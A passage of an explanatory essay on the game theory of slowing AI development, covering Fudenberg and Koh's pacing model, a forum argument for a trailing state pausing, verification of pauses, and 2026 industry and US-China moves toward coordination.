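The paper also considers the case where stopping does not end the danger, because existing systems might still cause a disaster. Then a higher background risk prolongs the race, because a firm that may be ruined anyway has less to lose by going on. A state that thinks today's systems are already close to catastrophe may reason the same way. A large m in the trust threshold has this effect.

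### Moving at the speed of safety research

Firms can avoid disaster by stopping altogether, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they can also slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed, and there is risk only while the leading firm is ahead of it. Firms can either race at top speed forever or pace. When they pace, the leader eventually waits for safety research and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance at the speed of safety research.

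Whether racing or pacing can last depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as equal progress by its rival lowers them. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, then of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both are. Above 1, only pacing is, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, since the period without risk is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

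Fear therefore helps here, and helps more when safety research is fast. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed instead of half, the two boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms pace. But when safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader races on even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would take too long. An agreement to pace has a better chance if the two sides make it early.

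The danger in the model is the same whichever firm is ahead, so the model cannot represent a government that fears its rival's laboratories but trusts its own.

Part of this result fails if a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because a racing equilibrium then exists at every level of risk. At intermediate levels, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short, since a firm that cheats can use the hidden period to build a lead that its rival will never close. With the figures above and a constant risk of 0.8 while ahead of safety research, the longest tolerable delay under Fudenberg and Koh's formula is a little over a quarter of the average time a racing leader would take to cause a disaster. They conclude that outside evaluators who work inside companies could help by shortening the delay.

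### Pausing from behind

A state with little chance of winning has another reason to stop. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a forum post, argues that a laggard that will lose anyway should lose to a leader that has time to be careful. If the laggard stops and proves it, the leader no longer needs to hurry and can spend some of its lead on safety. The laggard does not have to be confident that the leader will slow down, because its expected gain is the probability of a slowdown multiplied by the risk that a slowdown would remove.

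In the first worked example, a state with a 20% chance of winning faces a 22% risk if it races and a 20% risk if it yields. If there is a one-in-four chance that the leader then pauses and halves its own risk to 10%, the risk from yielding falls to 17.5%.

The post lists four conditions for the laggard:

- It cannot catch up at current speeds.
- The leader won't slow down so much out of caution that the laggard could overtake it.
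- The laggard would rather lose and survive than see a catastrophe.
- There is no worthwhile prize for coming second.

The leader, in turn, must be able to tell if the laggard restarts and to stay ahead if both do, and it must not expect a discovery during the pause that would let the laggard overtake it.

Creating these conditions can be dangerous. A leader who races harder makes it clearer that the laggard can't win, but makes the world less safe if the laggard keeps racing anyway. Promising to treat the loser well, or giving the leader better information about what the laggard is doing, is less risky.

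A leader that sees no danger at all gains nothing by waiting and may just enjoy an easier race. The post is therefore too generous to careless leaders when it also claims that the leader need not think the danger is high, because a reduction in risk that requires no sacrifice is always worth having. A pause by the trailing side works best on a leader that is careless because it is in a hurry, and does little about one that would be careless anyway.

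*Pause from behind losing heroically* has carried a note since May 2026 saying that its author mostly no longer agreed with it, because AI might advance too abruptly for the scenario to play out and a short pause seemed far from enough to solve alignment. Neither objection undermines the narrower point that a state far behind has little to lose by stopping, even if the leader uses the extra time badly. But this point does not clearly apply to the United States and China, since a laggard about seven months behind may still hope to win and, if it is hostile enough, may gamble instead of stopping.

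### Making the rival safer and easier to check

A government that fears its rival's carelessness can also try to reduce it directly. Suppose that in the first example the state gives its rival safety methods that cut the rival's risk by 5 points, from 20% to 15% without a race and from 25% to 20% in one. Racing and yielding then both carry a 15% risk, and the trust threshold is zero. With a much more careless rival, whose risk falls from 40% to 35% without a race and from 45% to 40% in one, the threshold drops only from 36% to 33%. Sharing methods is most useful where the case for racing was already weak. The rival also has to use the methods to be safer rather than to go faster, and Stafford and colleagues' results suggest it may not.

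Verification also reduces what the state loses if the rival refuses to pause. The trust threshold was calculated for a state that pauses alone and stays out of the race. If the state quickly learns that its rival is still racing and rejoins, it loses only some of its chance of winning. Suppose that chance drops from 50% to 40%, and racing from there carries a 19% risk. The threshold in the first example then falls from 17% to about 11%, and with the more careless rival it falls from 36% to about 13%. Early detection therefore lowers the threshold most for the state that is most afraid of its rival.

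Katzke and Futerman argue that if each side would rather keep the bargain than break it, such checks need only provide enough assurance to pass the critical level of trust. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout an economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike, as with ordinary AI. A project to build superintelligence should be easier to isolate, because at present it would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot. A state could reveal less by keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

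They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such a system across many scattered sites or with far less computing power. A pause might speed up that change, since researchers barred from building larger systems could still look for more efficient ones. Checks on data centres also would not detect systems that a company has already built and is using internally, and the delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concerns systems like these.

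### The calls to slow down in 2026

The leaders of the main American companies now say they would like to go more slowly if others did. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men as evidence that the companies face a coordination problem.

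In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urges the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The signatories wanted ways to verify and coordinate a slower pace, which the models above suggest are missing.

On 12 September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match that step and that Musk also endorsed the essay. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government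 intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. The most concrete result so far is Anthropic's six-week delay.

Evaluators inside American companies could show those companies that none of them is cheating. They would reassure Beijing less, because it has no reason to rely on their reports to the American public unless its own experts can check them. They would also tell Washington nothing about Chinese laboratories. The proposal deals with the race between companies first and leaves the race between states for later.

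The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day used a broader name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges anyone to slow down, but honest accident reports would give each government better evidence of the other's carelessness than published safety policies do.

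Attending talks is only weak evidence that a state would join a pause, because a government that meant to carry on building would also like to hear about its rival's accidents. Suppose an American official puts the chance of China joining at 15%, and thinks that 90% of governments willing to pause would agree to talks, as would 60% of unwilling ones. China's agreement then raises the official's estimate to about 21%. In the first worked example, that is enough to make pausing safer than racing. But if the official thinks China would run a 40% risk when left alone, the estimate would have to reach 36%, and 21% is well short of that.
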